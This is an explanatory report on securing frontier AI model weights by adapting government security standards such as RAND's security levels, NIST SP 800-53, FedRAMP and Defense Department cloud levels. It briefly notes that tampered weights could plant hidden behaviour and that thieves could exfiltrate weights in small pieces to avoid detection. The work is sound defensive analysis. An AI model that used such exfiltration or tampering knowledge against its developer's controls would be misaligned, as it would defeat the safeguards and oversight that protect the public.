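# Government Secrecy and Defense Security Standards as Models for Protecting AI Weights

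## Model weights and how governments protect secrets

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They encode nearly everything the model can do, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model. The weights file of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is therefore worth stealing for foreign states as well as rival companies. Governments have spent decades writing rules to protect valuable secrets from capable spies, including catalogs of computer security requirements, standards for secure rooms, background checks, and nuclear secrecy law. Since 2025, several proposals for protecting weights have borrowed from these rules, mostly the American ones. How far the rules can be applied to weights depends on the properties of the file and the assumptions behind the rules.

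### The file and its copies

A language model produces its answers by running a user's text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the answers improve. Training is expensive. The US research organization RAND (2024), whose *Securing AI Model Weights* supplies much of the field's vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout that the numbers fit into. RAND put the computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The thief can also undo the developer's safety training, as Thiergart (2025)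 points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights.

The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, and sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. Nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. The think tank IAPS, in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, therefore calls weights "uniquely defensible" compared with ideas. The contrast is fair, since RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes techniques and know-how that are spread across code, documents and people's heads, some of which a spy could pick up from a glance at a screen. Size helps a good deal against theft over a network, but two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, so it helps rather little against someone with physical access to the machine.

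A model's weights exist in more than one copy. During training, the model is in the memory of a cluster of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. The developer regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the model's state, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint is worth almost as much as the finished model, and storage systems hold both the checkpoints and the final weights. Once the model goes on sale, every group of machines that answers users' requests loads its own copy, so a popular model exists in many places at once. Researchers load more copies to test and modify it. RAND also counts installations where a separate organization runs the model on its own premises. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, but expected developers to scale back this practice.

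All of these machines need constant access to the weights, but very few people do. An engineer can study the model's behavior by sending it questions, and even someone who retrains it can work through software that doesn't give them the file. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorized access falls to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's answer is that narrower software interfaces ease the conflict, which seems right up to a point, although somebody must still build and repair the interfaces.

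### Why states change the problem

A company can buy most of the protection it needs against criminals on the open market. States have more time and money, and methods that criminals lack. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing and bribery to reading the electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment. It judges eight of them likely out of reach for criminal groups and insiders but feasible for state operations. RAND warns that its list probably understates the threat, because the public never hears of most operations by the best-resourced states.

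RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should thwart amateurs, and SL2 should thwart professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort. SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable and thought that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought no system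 could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND includes several government standards in its lists of measures for the upper levels. SL3 includes the rules for defense contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest grade of the federal program that approves commercial cloud services. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most closely held intelligence.

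Frontier developers are some way below the highest security level. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputes the assessments and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. But the company's own August risk report treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together unknown software flaws, as outside the scope of its current safeguards. Anthropic and its critics therefore largely agree about its protection against states. A few days after the *Financial Times* report, the National Security Agency (NSA) said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the AI companies' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating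 with AI labs against foreign threats*).

There is also an economic reason to look beyond the companies. The think tank IAPS expects private firms to spend too little on preventing theft, because a stolen model may harm national security and other firms, and the company that lost it bears only part of that harm. IAPS concedes, however, that foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems. Government rules are the obvious precedent because governments have faced these attackers longest, but that is a weaker reason to follow them than a record of success would be.

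Even perfect protection of the weights file would not prevent distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese firms that had collected American models' answers in bulk and used them to train their own. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so rules for guarding a secret do little against it while the developer sells access to the model to the public.

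### How the United States grades its secrets

Presidents, more than Congress, have set the American rules on classified information. Their executive orders typically lay down who may classify, at what levels, who gets access and when the secrecy ends, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) has three levels, and the harm that an official expects from a leak decides between them:

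- Confidential: damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

Only the president, the vice president and officials authorized in writing may make the original decision to classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure could cause. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, they must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is only about the level, they must choose the lower one.

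Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is classified intelligence that the government restricts to people admitted to a named compartment, usually because it would reveal a source or a method. It is not a fourth classification level, though people often talk as if it were. Someone with a Top Secret clearance who has not been admitted to the compartment has no right to see it.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below all the classified levels. It does not meet the test for classification, but a law or government-wide policy still requires that it be protected. Technical data about military equipment is a typical example. The CUI rules apply to ordinary companies on ordinary office networks, so they are the government regime closest to what a technology firm already does.

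### What the regimes have in common

The government has built a number of separate regimes around these categories. They differ in age and strictness, and different agencies run them, but they have the same parts. Each applies only to a defined category of information or, for nuclear weapons, of objects. It prescribes controls, such as encryption, locks or logs. It limits access to people who have passed some form of vetting, and it confines the protected thing to an approved place, which may be a room, a building or a defined computer system. Somebody other than the people doing the daily work assesses whether these requirements are met, and there is a penalty if they are not.

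| Regime | Category | Required controls | Vetted people | Approved place | Assessor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | National security information that the government owns or controls | Markings, locked storage, need-to-know | Holders of a clearance at the right level | Approved safes, rooms and networks | Agency security officials | Loss of clearance or job; prosecution |
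| NIST SP 800-53, high baseline | Federal systems where a breach could do severe or catastrophic harm | Long list from a federal catalog | Staff screened for their role | The system's defined boundary | Assessor, then an agency official | Loss of permission to operate |
| FedRAMP High and Defense Department impact levels | Government data in commercial clouds | SP 800-53 controls plus cloud rules | Screened staff; cleared citizens for Secret data | The authorized cloud service | Independent assessor, then the government | Loss of authorization and government customers |
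| CUI and its certification program, CMMC | CUI on contractors' systems | NIST SP 800-171; additions at the top level | Screened staff | The contractor's defined systems | The company, an accredited assessor or the Defense Department | Loss of contracts; liability for false claims |
| Secure facilities (SCIFs) | SCI | Construction, alarms, checks for leaking signals | People admitted to the compartment | An accredited room or building | Accrediting official | Loss of accreditation |
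| Industrial security program | Classified information at companies | Federal rules for contractors | Cleared staff and senior managers | A company with a facility clearance | Mostly a Defense Department agency | Loss of the clearance and classified work |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapon and nuclear material information | Energy Department and nuclear regulator's rules | Holders of a nuclear access authorization | Approved facilities | Energy Department or nuclear regulator | Prison, up to life in the gravest cases |
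| Two-person control | Nuclear weapons and certain codes and keys | No one alone with the item | Staff under continuous reliability checks | Marked zones | Military or agency inspectors | Removal from duty; discipline |

The last two columns are the hardest for an AI developer to copy. A company can choose to encrypt its data, screen its staff and secure its buildings to any of these standards, but it cannot give itself an inspector with legal powers. Most of the penalties affect only those who want a contract, authorization or clearance from the government. A developer that adopts the controls voluntarily bears the expense and gets perhaps most of the security, but nothing outside the company stops it from relaxing them when they slow a product launch.

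### Whose secret it is

Ownership is the obstacle to classifying the weights of a model that a company trained with its own money. Under the Obama administration's order, information can be classified only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the government owns the information, produced it or had someone produce it, or controls it. Privately developed weights belong to the company, as its source code does. They could well fit the order's list of subjects, which includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and an official might easily describe the damage from a theft, but meeting those conditions is not enough, however powerful the model is.

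The position changes when the government is a party to the work. A model that a company trains for an agency under contract could meet the ownership condition, and a model trained on classified data raises the question of whether its weights reveal that data. Under the order, a contractor, licensee or grantee that produces information it believes should be secret must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The information must still meet the ownership condition. Restricted Data is the notable exception in American law, because the Atomic Energy Act can cover nuclear weapon information that private people developed on their own, but no comparable statute covers AI models.

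Federal policy has so far worked around this starting point without changing it. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which includes an item headed "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". The full text, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It gives the lead to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the standards institute NIST, working with industry. The facilities must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's wording for SL5.

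The item concerns data centers where the government will run models on its own sensitive data, so a standard written under it would not automatically bind a company that trains a commercial model elsewhere. For private developers, the plan has a separate, softer item under which agencies are to collaborate with them against hackers and insiders. Still, a technical standard written for government purchases can be used more widely, and IAPS found that no security standard specific to AI data centers existed. Two efforts have since begun to address this. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced a workshop for July 2026 in response to the plan, and IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a nonprofit project, set out to draft a standard for SL5.

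## The NIST SP 800-53 high baseline applied to model weights

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must apply a minimum set of these controls to most of their systems, and any company may use the catalog voluntarily. The federal cloud program and the Defense Department's cloud rules draw on the same catalog, so a developer that works through it has also done much of the work of meeting their requirements.

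The catalog has 20 families of controls, each with a two-letter code. AC-3, for example, belongs to the access control family and requires a system to enforce its rules about who may access what. A number in parentheses marks an enhancement, an optional addition to the parent control. AC-3(2) adds dual authorization, which requires two people to approve an action.

Few systems need the whole catalog. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) therefore contains three preselected sets of controls, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. To use them, an organization rates its information, applies the highest rating to the whole system, picks the matching baseline, adjusts it, and checks that the controls work.

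### Rating the weights

The ratings come from FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which covers three security objectives. Confidentiality means that nobody reads the information without permission, integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, and availability means that authorized users can access it when they need it. For each objective, the organization estimates how much harm a failure would cause. The rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

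The rating takes into account harm to other organizations and to the nation as well as harm to the owner. In principle, this addresses IAPS's concern that a developer bears only part of the damage from a theft, but a developer that uses the standard voluntarily assigns its own rating, and nobody overrules it if it is too low. The standard does not apply to classified information or national security systems, which have their own rules (NIST, 2004).

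Take a storage system that holds a frontier model's finished weights and its recent checkpoints. A developer might rate it like this:

- Confidentiality: high. A theft would give a foreign state the model, and nobody can recall a copied file.
- Integrity: high. Someone who altered the weights could plant hidden behavior in the model, which would reach every user once the serving machines loaded the new file.
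- Availability: moderate. If the store went down, machines already answering users would carry on with the copies in their memory. A training run might stall because it could not save checkpoints, which would be expensive but short of catastrophic.

The availability rating is the most debatable of the three. Losing the only copy of a model that cost $100 million to train might well count as severe harm. The moderate rating depends on other copies existing, as they usually do.

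The system's overall rating is the highest of its three ratings, a rule called the high-water mark. Here the ratings are high, high and moderate, so the system is rated high. NIST justifies the rule on the grounds that a failure of one objective usually ends up affecting the others. For example, an intruder who can alter the store's access settings can soon read the weights.

The developer also has to decide where the system begins and ends. The cluster that serves users holds the same weights as the store, so its confidentiality rating must be the same, and its availability rating is probably high because an outage makes the product unavailable. A developer will therefore have several high-impact systems. Securing the store to the high baseline would achieve little if the serving cluster had weaker protection.

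FIPS 199 categorizes systems by the harm a breach could cause, whereas RAND's security levels are defined by the attackers a system should be able to withstand. So a hospital's patient records and a frontier model's weights could both be rated high impact under FIPS 199, although the most capable intelligence services would probably spend far more on stealing the weights.

### What the high baseline requires

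The high baseline contains 370 controls and enhancements, according to *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* on myctrl.tools, a third-party reference site. It includes everything in the low and moderate baselines. The table covers the subjects that matter most for weights, along with some related entries that are not in the baseline.

| Subject | Control | What it means for a weights file | In the high baseline? |
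|---|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement | AC-3 | The storage system refuses to open the file for any person or program without permission | Yes |
| | AC-3(2) | Two authorized people must approve an action such as exporting the file | No |
| Least privilege | AC-6 | A researcher's account can query or retrain the model through software but cannot read the file | Yes |
| Boundary protection | SC-7, SC-7(5) | The store refuses every network connection that is not on an approved list | Yes |
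| | SC-7(10) | The developer blocks the routes by which the file could leave, and tests the blocks | No |
| Encryption | SC-8(1), SC-28(1) | Nobody can read the file on a disk or a network link without the key | Yes |
| Audit | AU-2, AU-10, AU-12 | The system logs actions such as reading or copying the file and ties each to an identity | Yes |
| Location of copies | CM-12 | The developer records which machines hold the weights and who can reach them | Yes |
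| Media | MP-4, MP-5, MP-6 | Staff lock up drives that hold checkpoints, track them in transit and wipe them before disposal | Yes |
| Personnel screening | PS-3 | The company screens people before giving them access | Yes |
| | PS-3(1), PS-3(4) | People with access hold a clearance or a particular citizenship | No |
| Supply chain | SR-9, SR-10, SR-11 | The developer checks servers and accelerators for tampering and counterfeit parts | Yes |
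| | SR-4 | The developer keeps a history of where each component came from | No |

Several of these controls would improve on loose practice at a young company. For example, researchers forget to delete the copies they made for experiments, and a company cannot protect copies it does not know about. A thorough inventory under CM-12 would find the laptop copies that Thiergart mentioned.

The high baseline adds important protections that the moderate baseline does not require. These include penetration testing, in which a team tries to break into the system (CA-8), and monitoring of accounts for unusual behavior (AC-2(12)). The high baseline also requires extra monitoring of privileged users (SI-4(20)) and storage of the logs on a separate machine, where an intruder in the main system cannot easily erase them (AU-9(2)).

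Encryption protects weights less than it protects most files. The two controls in the table cover the file on disk and in transit, but an accelerator needs the weights decrypted to compute with them. A serving cluster runs these computations all day, so an intruder who controls a serving machine may not need to break any encryption.

### What the high baseline leaves out

NIST lists several conditions that the baselines do not address, including insider threats and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded attackers, often states, who stay inside a network for a long time. An organization facing these conditions will likely need additional controls from the catalog. A frontier developer faces both, so even the high baseline is incomplete for it by NIST's own account.

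The baseline does offer some protection against such attackers. It includes separation of duties (AC-5), so that no single employee controls a whole sensitive process, and, like every baseline, it includes insider threat training. But it lacks the most relevant enhancements.

Dual authorization is the clearest omission from the high baseline. The catalog has five entries for it, none of which is in any baseline. AC-3(2) covers privileged commands and other actions that the organization names, and the rest cover audit logs, system changes, the deletion of backups and the wiping of media. In a system that meets every requirement of the high baseline, an administrator with the right permissions could therefore copy the weights without a second person's approval. The logs should show the copying, but only after it has happened.

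The baselines probably omit this requirement because thousands of ordinary federal systems use them, and finding a second person for every sensitive command in a benefits office would slow the work considerably. But few people ever need to handle the raw file of a model's weights, so requiring two people to approve an export would interrupt very little. Machines would still load the weights automatically, under rules that two people had approved in advance.

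The other major omission is SC-7(10), which requires an organization to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of information, and to test whether its measures work. The high baseline contains seven of SC-7's 26 active enhancements. One of them, SC-7(5), closes all connections except approved ones, but an intruder can still send the weights through an approved connection, such as a link to a backup provider. The baseline also includes SI-4(4), which requires the organization to monitor outgoing traffic for anything unusual. Two terabytes leaving in one night should stand out, but a thief could avoid notice by sending the file in small pieces over months. For a file this large, a strict cap on outgoing data is one plausible way to provide the prevention that SC-7(10) requires.

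Some of the missing controls appear in the rules for Defense Department clouds, which run up to impact level 6 (IL6) for Secret data. myctrl.tools' *DoD SRG vRev 5* maps the catalog to these levels, with separate moderate and high versions of IL4. The site describes itself as a reference tool and not an authoritative source. None of the controls in this table is in NIST's high baseline:

| Control | Purpose | Lowest level in the mapping |
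|---|---|---|
| CA-8(2) | Exercises in which a team imitates a real attacker | IL4 moderate |
| SI-4(18) | Analysis of traffic for hidden exfiltration | IL4 moderate |
| SC-7(10) | Prevention of exfiltration | IL4 high |
| RA-10 | Active searches for intruders already inside | IL5 |
| AU-9(5) | Dual authorization for actions on audit logs | IL5 |
| AC-3(2) | Dual authorization for privileged commands and other named actions | IL6 |
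| PE-19 | Protection against leaking electromagnetic signals | IL6 |
| RA-6 | Sweeps for hidden listening devices | IL6 |
| AC-4(7) | Hardware that lets data flow in one direction only | None |
| SC-31 | Analysis of covert channels, unintended ways to pass data | None |

If the mapping is right, the Defense Department requires exfiltration prevention for some unclassified data but dual authorization under AC-3(2) only for Secret data. A developer could therefore satisfy the rules for every unclassified level and still allow one administrator to export the weights. The last two rows list strong measures from the catalog that even the Secret level leaves optional.

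### Adjusting the baseline

NIST expects an organization to tailor the baseline it chooses, which can mean removing controls that do not apply, substituting others, filling in details and adding whatever is missing. The organization must account for every control in the baseline and justify in writing any it removes. Responsible officials must approve the result, and at a private developer those officials are the company's own managers.

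The high-water mark puts the store in the high baseline even though its availability rating is moderate. But where a control supports only one objective, the organization may downgrade it to match the rating for that objective, provided that a risk assessment supports the change and the change does not weaken the protection of security-relevant information. NIST lists the controls that may qualify, and fifteen of those that support only availability are in the high baseline but not the moderate one. The developer could drop them and keep the remaining 355.

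The 15 controls include an alternate power supply, automatic fire suppression, a deadline for restoring the system and the transfer of backups to a second site. Most data centers will want the first three anyway. Transferring backups improves availability but can make theft easier, because every backup of the weights is another copy to guard. Even without the transfer requirement, the moderate baseline calls for an alternate storage site and an alternate processing site (CP-6 and CP-7). Only a low availability rating would remove those, along with 18 other controls. A developer could perhaps justify a low rating for an archive of retired models, but would struggle to justify one for a store that a training run writes to every few hours.

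None of this affects the controls that protect confidentiality, so a developer that cited its moderate availability rating to justify weaker access rules would be misusing the method.

Tailoring also allows compensating controls, which replace a baseline control that is impractical or too expensive and should give comparable protection. NIST's example is a small organization that has too few people to separate duties and relies instead on more frequent audits, training or stronger screening. A young AI company could reasonably make the same argument, but this is a poor substitution for protecting weights, because an audit detects a theft after it has happened, while separated duties might have prevented it.

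A system can also inherit common controls, which another part of the organization or an outside provider runs for several systems. A weights store might inherit its guards from the data center operator and its logins from the company's main identity system. This saves money and is often more reliable than duplicating the controls, but an attacker who takes over the company's identity system may also get into the store. The store's owner is supposed to judge whether an inherited control is strong enough, and in this case a separate login system looks worth the expense.

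### The blanks that organizations fill in themselves

Many controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. The control specifies what the organization must do, and the organization fills in how often, for how long or for which items. Laws, contracts or agency policies sometimes set these values. A company that voluntarily adopts the baseline chooses them itself.

Suppose two developers both adopt the high baseline. One scans its weight storage for vulnerabilities every day, keeps its logs for three years, repeats background checks annually and hires a team to attack the storage every quarter. The other scans once a month, keeps its logs for 90 days, repeats background checks only when someone changes jobs and tests the storage every two years. Both can honestly claim to meet RA-5, AU-11, PS-3 and CA-8. But if an intruder stayed hidden for six months, the developer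 with 90 days of logs could not find out how the break-in began.

Adding the missing enhancements does not fix this. AC-3(2) contains a blank for the actions that require two people. A developer could adopt the control, list only the deletion of weights, and leave any single administrator free to copy them. An outsider who hears that a company "meets the NIST high baseline", or even that it has added dual authorization, learns little without seeing how the company filled in the blanks.

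Once an organization chooses its parameter values, they become a permanent part of the control, and it must document them in its security plan. NIST also sees benefits in common values for organizations that often work together. Frontier developers could agree on minimum values for the dozen or so parameters that matter most for weights, which would probably achieve more than another general promise to follow the standard.

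### Checking that the controls work

An assessor then examines documents, interviews staff and tests the system to see whether the controls are in place and effective. The moderate and high baselines require independent assessors, and the high baseline also requires an independent team for penetration testing. "Independent" here means impartial, so a separate team inside the company can qualify, whereas FedRAMP uses outside firms. After the assessment, a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system operate.

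Assessors have traditionally marked each control as passed or failed. NIST points out that one failed control may not matter to the protection as a whole, and it suggests grouping controls that together produce a capability and judging the capability. For weights, a sensible capability would be that nobody can remove a usable copy without both approval and detection. That depends on access rules, encryption keys, network limits, logs and physical security. A system might pass on each of these and still fail as a whole if, for example, the person who approves exports can also edit the logs. An assessor who checks 370 items one at a time could easily miss this problem.

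### How an overlay works

Tailoring adapts a baseline to one system. When many systems share the same problem, a group can do the tailoring once and publish the result as an overlay. An overlay can add, change or remove controls, explain what a control means for a particular technology, and set parameter values for everyone who uses the overlay. NIST has published one for industrial control systems, where a badly timed security measure could stop a power plant.

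An overlay normally identifies the catalog version it builds on, describes the systems and information it covers, and gives criteria for deciding whether it applies. The main part goes through the controls one by one and gives the reason for each choice. An overlay can start from one of the three baselines or be independent of them, as overlays for very specific needs such as classified information often are. NIST suggests overlays for particular kinds of threat, naming advanced persistent threats and insiders, the two kinds the baselines leave out.

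An overlay for frontier weights could therefore fix most of the faults described above without a new catalog. It would start from the high baseline and add two controls: AC-3(2), with its blank filled in to cover any export of weights and any change to the list of programs that can read them, and SC-7(10), with a fixed frequency for the tests. It could also remove or limit the availability controls that create more copies of the weights. An industry group could publish the overlay, since it does not have to come from the government. NIST warns only that widely different overlays on the same topic may do more harm than good.

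An overlay, however, binds a company only if a law, a contract or the company's own policy requires it.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST has been working on overlays for AI since 2025. It called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS, and published a concept paper in August of that year. On October 20, 2026, it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, or COSIS, as NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* records. An executive order of September 29, 2026 had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new name follows that order and does not signal a narrower focus on the most powerful models. The project has five proposed use cases:

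- adapting and using generative models, such as chat assistants;
- using and fine-tuning predictive models;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents together;
- security controls for developers.

The project page lists model weights among the components the overlays will address. Of the five use cases, the one for developers is most likely to matter for a company guarding frontier weights, because the other four mainly concern organizations that use models.

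The detailed work so far covers predictive models. An annotated outline from January 2026 (NIST, 2026) uses the examples of a system that predicts when machinery will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. It assumes that the organization has rated its AI systems as moderate impact and already follows the moderate baseline. That is reasonable for a résumé filter but would be a bad starting point for frontier weights, because the overlay would have to add the penetration testing, separate log storage and account monitoring that the high baseline already contains. NIST says it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

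The outline's format is promising. Each entry states whether the control is in the moderate baseline, which stage of a model's life it applies to, what the organization should already have in place, and which known attacks on AI systems it addresses. The entry for least privilege (AC-6) would suit a weights store almost unchanged. It suggests giving training pipelines, user-facing services and monitoring agents separate identities, and limiting each service account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

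The outline's content is thinner. It works through 11 controls as examples and lists 48 more as candidates. It adds explanatory discussion to all 11 but does not change the wording of any requirement. It proposes a parameter value for only one control, RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning. The organization would scan when it deploys a system, after significant changes to the model, and otherwise at intervals it chooses, which leaves the most important part of the parameter, the routine scanning interval, unspecified.

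The outline adds SC-7(10) and notes that it lies outside the moderate baseline. Dual authorization under AC-3(2) is not among the examples or the candidates. The treatment of exfiltration also shows how much a predictive model differs from a frontier one. The entry applies to deployment and maintenance but not to training, on the assumption that exfiltration may do less harm during development and that ordinary IT measures may be able to prevent it then. It mainly addresses attackers who learn about the model or its training data by sending it inputs. A frontier developer must also protect the model during training, because valuable late checkpoints may be on a cluster that hundreds of researchers use.

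NIST planned to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive overlay for public comment by June 2026. The remaining volumes were to follow in 2026 and 2027, with final versions in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page, last updated in October 2026, still lists the January outline as its latest document. NIST plans to publish the volume for developers after the one on generative models. Until then, developers who want to apply SP 800-53 to their weights have to start from the general high baseline and choose the additions and parameter values themselves.

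## FedRAMP High and Defense Department cloud impact levels

A company that applies SP 800-53 voluntarily rates its own system, sets the values that the controls leave open and decides how much risk to accept. It cannot make all of these decisions alone if it wants to sell a cloud service to the federal government. FedRAMP, a program of the General Services Administration, sets the security requirements for such services, and agencies generally need its approval before they can use one. The Defense Department adds its own requirements for military data. Some of OpenAI's models already run in clouds that meet both sets of requirements, but whether their weights are well protected from theft depends largely on which machines the approval covers.

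### What an authorization adds

An authorization is an official's formal decision that a system may operate or hold government data at a stated level. It adds several things to the list of controls:

- a boundary, which settles which machines, software, people and outside services count as part of the system;
- a security plan, which explains how the system meets each requirement inside that boundary;
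- an independent assessor, who checks the plan against the real system;
- an accountable official, who accepts the remaining risk on the government's behalf;
- continuing monitoring, because a system that was secure in March may not be in September.

Most cloud services run on another company's infrastructure and inherit some of its controls. If a model developer serves agencies from Amazon's data centers, Amazon's authorization is the evidence that the guards, locked cages and disk wiping are adequate. The safety of the weights then depends partly on Amazon's staff, but the developer still has to show who can log in to its software and how it manages its encryption keys.

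### How a service obtains FedRAMP High

FedRAMP changed its terminology in 2026. It now grants "certifications", and it has replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes B, C and D. Class A is a new entry level for companies that plan to seek a higher class. FedRAMP High is now Class D, although most people still use the old name.

There are also two types of certification. Rev5, the older type, relies mainly on documented plans and SP 800-53 controls, while 20x, which FedRAMP launched in 2025, relies mainly on measured results. No service had a 20x certification at Class D in early November 2026, as Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported. For now, a company that wants FedRAMP High has to use Rev5, and the process runs roughly as follows:

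1. The company chooses its target class and path. It can apply with the backing of an agency or directly to FedRAMP.
2. It identifies everything inside the boundary and documents how information flows through it.
3. It puts the high baseline's controls in place. FedRAMP has long filled in many of the blanks itself, which removes some of the freedom that a voluntary adopter has.
4. It records how it meets each requirement and why it chose that approach. Under the 2026 rules, this Security Decision Record replaces the traditional security plan.
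5. It hires an independent assessor from a list that FedRAMP recognizes. The assessor tests the company's explanations and reports any disagreements.
6. FedRAMP makes the final assessment and decides whether to certify the service.
7. Each agency that wants the service reviews the evidence, and one of its own officials decides whether to authorize its use.

The company pays the assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. FedRAMP allows assessors to discuss testing methods and offer advice, but expects them to stay independent enough to challenge the company's claims. FedRAMP also conducts its own review. Both the assessor and this review provide a stronger check than a team of the developer's own employees, which can count as independent under the NIST baseline alone.

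### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

In June 2026, FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single rulebook that replaced a collection of guidance documents and FAQs. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), says the rules took effect on July 4 for new 20x certifications. They apply to existing certifications and new Rev5 certifications from January 1, 2027, with grace periods that vary by rule.

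A certified company must now send a quarterly report listing the vulnerabilities it has accepted, the major changes it has made, the agencies using the service and any reported incidents. It must also give 30 business days' notice before making a change that brings substantial new risk, but routine changes require no notice.

The old rules gave companies one hour to report any security incident. The deadline now depends on the class of the service and the incident's likely effect on agencies, rated from N1 to N5, with N5 the most severe. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) gives a Class D service 15 minutes to send its first report of an incident rated N3 or above, and an hour for lower ratings. A Class C service has an hour for incidents rated N3 or above. A company that does not rate an incident promptly must treat it as N5. Since every current Class D service is Rev5,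 the 15-minute deadline becomes compulsory only in January 2027, with a grace period until June.

The rules on software flaws are at least as demanding. Companies have two or four days to begin reducing the risk from the most serious flaws that attackers can reach from the internet, according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). A 20x service must also verify the state of its machines at least every three days. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, said of companies that cannot patch within days, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". These requirements would better protect weights on any machine they covered. For example, a check every three days should find within the week a badly configured storage server that an annual audit can miss for eleven months.

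### The state of the Class D pilot

FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* (September 2026) proposes a pilot to extend 20x to Class D, aiming for more assurance than the existing Rev5 Class D provides. Class D services would hold data whose loss or corruption could cause catastrophic harm, including deaths. The plan limits the pilot to 10 participants and adds foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to the assessment. After the pilot, a company would have to hold a Class C certification for six months without corrective action before it could move up to Class D.

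Applications were due to open on December 1, but FedRAMP has postponed the pilot until January 2027. *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a guide by the security firm Lazarus Alliance, says FedRAMP expects to announce new dates by mid-December and that this phase will last at least until June 2027. FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. If the pilot is delayed much further, a company that has not applied under Rev5 by that date may have no way to get a new FedRAMP High certification for some time.

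The more detailed proposal that followed in October would require companies to track their FOCI but let each agency decide how much is acceptable. This matters for frontier developers because several have raised money abroad. Some also face a more practical obstacle, because 20x began with services that run on infrastructure FedRAMP had already certified, and the rules for companies that run their own data centers are still in development. A developer therefore cannot yet count on 20x to cover its own training and serving sites.

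### What the Defense Department adds

The Defense Department assigns cloud services impact levels based on the data they may hold. The numbering skips 1 and 3 because the department merged those levels into the others, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explains. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, grants a service a provisional authorization at one of these levels. The official responsible for a military system then decides whether to use the service. FedRAMP work counts toward this process, so a company with FedRAMP High does not have to prove everything again.

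| Level | Data | Location | Separation | Provider's staff | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity information | United States or department premises | Software separation between customers | Screened for their role | Internet |
| IL4 | CUI | United States or department premises | Software separation between customers | US persons only, if they can access the data | The department's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway |
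| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | United States or department premises | Physical separation from non-federal customers | US persons only, if they can access the data | The department's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway |
| IL6 | Information up to Secret | Cleared facilities | Infrastructure dedicated to classified work | US citizens with a clearance | The department's Secret network |

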